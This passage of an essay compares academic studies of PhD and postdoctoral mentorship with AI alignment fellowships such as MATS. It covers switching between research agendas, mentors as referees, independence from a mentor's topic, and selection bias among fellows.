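The measured disadvantages of changing field are a poor guide to moving between alignment agendas. The average change in the PhD study was about as large as going from physics to astronomy. Interpretability and AI control would probably both count as computer science, so the distance between them would be zero by that study's measure. A fellow who switches between them keeps most of the same programming skills and many of the same contacts. After only 12 weeks, the fellow also has little specialist reputation to lose. The disadvantages are probably greater for someone moving from experiments on language models to ARC's mathematical theory, because the required training differs much more.

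Entering alignment from another field is closer to the kind of move that the PhD study measured, and a biologist or physicist has already made that move by joining a stream. MATS's summer 2026 scoring imposed a similar penalty by marking applicants down for less relevant experience. The academic finding about referees seems especially relevant to these newcomers, because a mentor can become their first referee in the field. A fellow can get that benefit without staying in the mentor's agenda, as long as they do work that the mentor can describe.

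The results on two mentors may also apply to fellows who already have a PhD. Their doctoral adviser is the first mentor and the alignment researcher is the second, so a neuroscientist in an interpretability stream could combine both kinds of expertise. A fellow straight from an undergraduate degree may have nothing to combine yet. In both cases, the higher failure rate among students of very different supervisors is a reason to pick a project that uses some existing skill.

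It is too early to test the long-term findings directly in alignment. If alignment careers developed at the pace of those in the prizewinner study, the first MATS cohort might not show the benefits of the best mentors until about 2032. By then, many of the mentors' original agendas may have changed so much that a researcher's distance from them means little.

#### When the mentor may become the employer

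Universities want new professors to show that they can run their own research programme. Ma and colleagues suggest that writing many papers with a mentor may make graduates look dependent and so count against them. A team leader at an AI company might instead take the same papers as evidence that someone already knows the codebase and the research questions. In that case, fellows have an incentive to stay close to their mentor's topic, at least until after their first job.

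The finding that graduates should write fewer papers with their mentor is therefore among the least likely to carry over to alignment fellowships. If Johannes Treutlein kept publishing with Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, he would seem to lack independence by the academic measure, even if he were choosing his own questions. The measure is even less useful in large research teams, where a manager's name may appear on papers that somebody else led.

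Postdoctoral mentors may be the closer academic comparison for fellowship mentors, since both supervise people shortly before a long-term job. Trainees whose work was close to their postdoctoral mentor's were more likely to stay in academia. But the study counted trainees as successful only if they later trained someone else, so it can't show whether a staff researcher at a company is doing well. MATS could apply a similar test by counting how many fellows later become mentors and checking whether they work on their own mentor's agenda or a different one.

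Staying close to a mentor's topic isn't good for a fellow's thinking just because an employer prefers it. A fellow who stays in an agenda to get a job may have less reason to look for its weaknesses, and may find it harder to leave if the company closes the team. Academic studies can't settle how serious that risk is, because academic mentors seldom fully control a graduate's next job.

#### Which fellows become independent

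Selection probably distorts comparisons between fellows at least as much as comparisons between doctoral students. If fellows from the more open streams later do more original work, the freedom may have contributed, but their mentors also picked them for independence. Even within one stream, mentors may give the most freedom to the fellows they trust most.

Researchers could reduce this problem by recording, before the programme, each applicant's previous research and how many of their projects they had chosen themselves. They could then compare fellows with similar histories who joined streams with different amounts of freedom. Without that comparison, the academic results are a weak reason for a newcomer to reject a mentor's project for their own untested idea.
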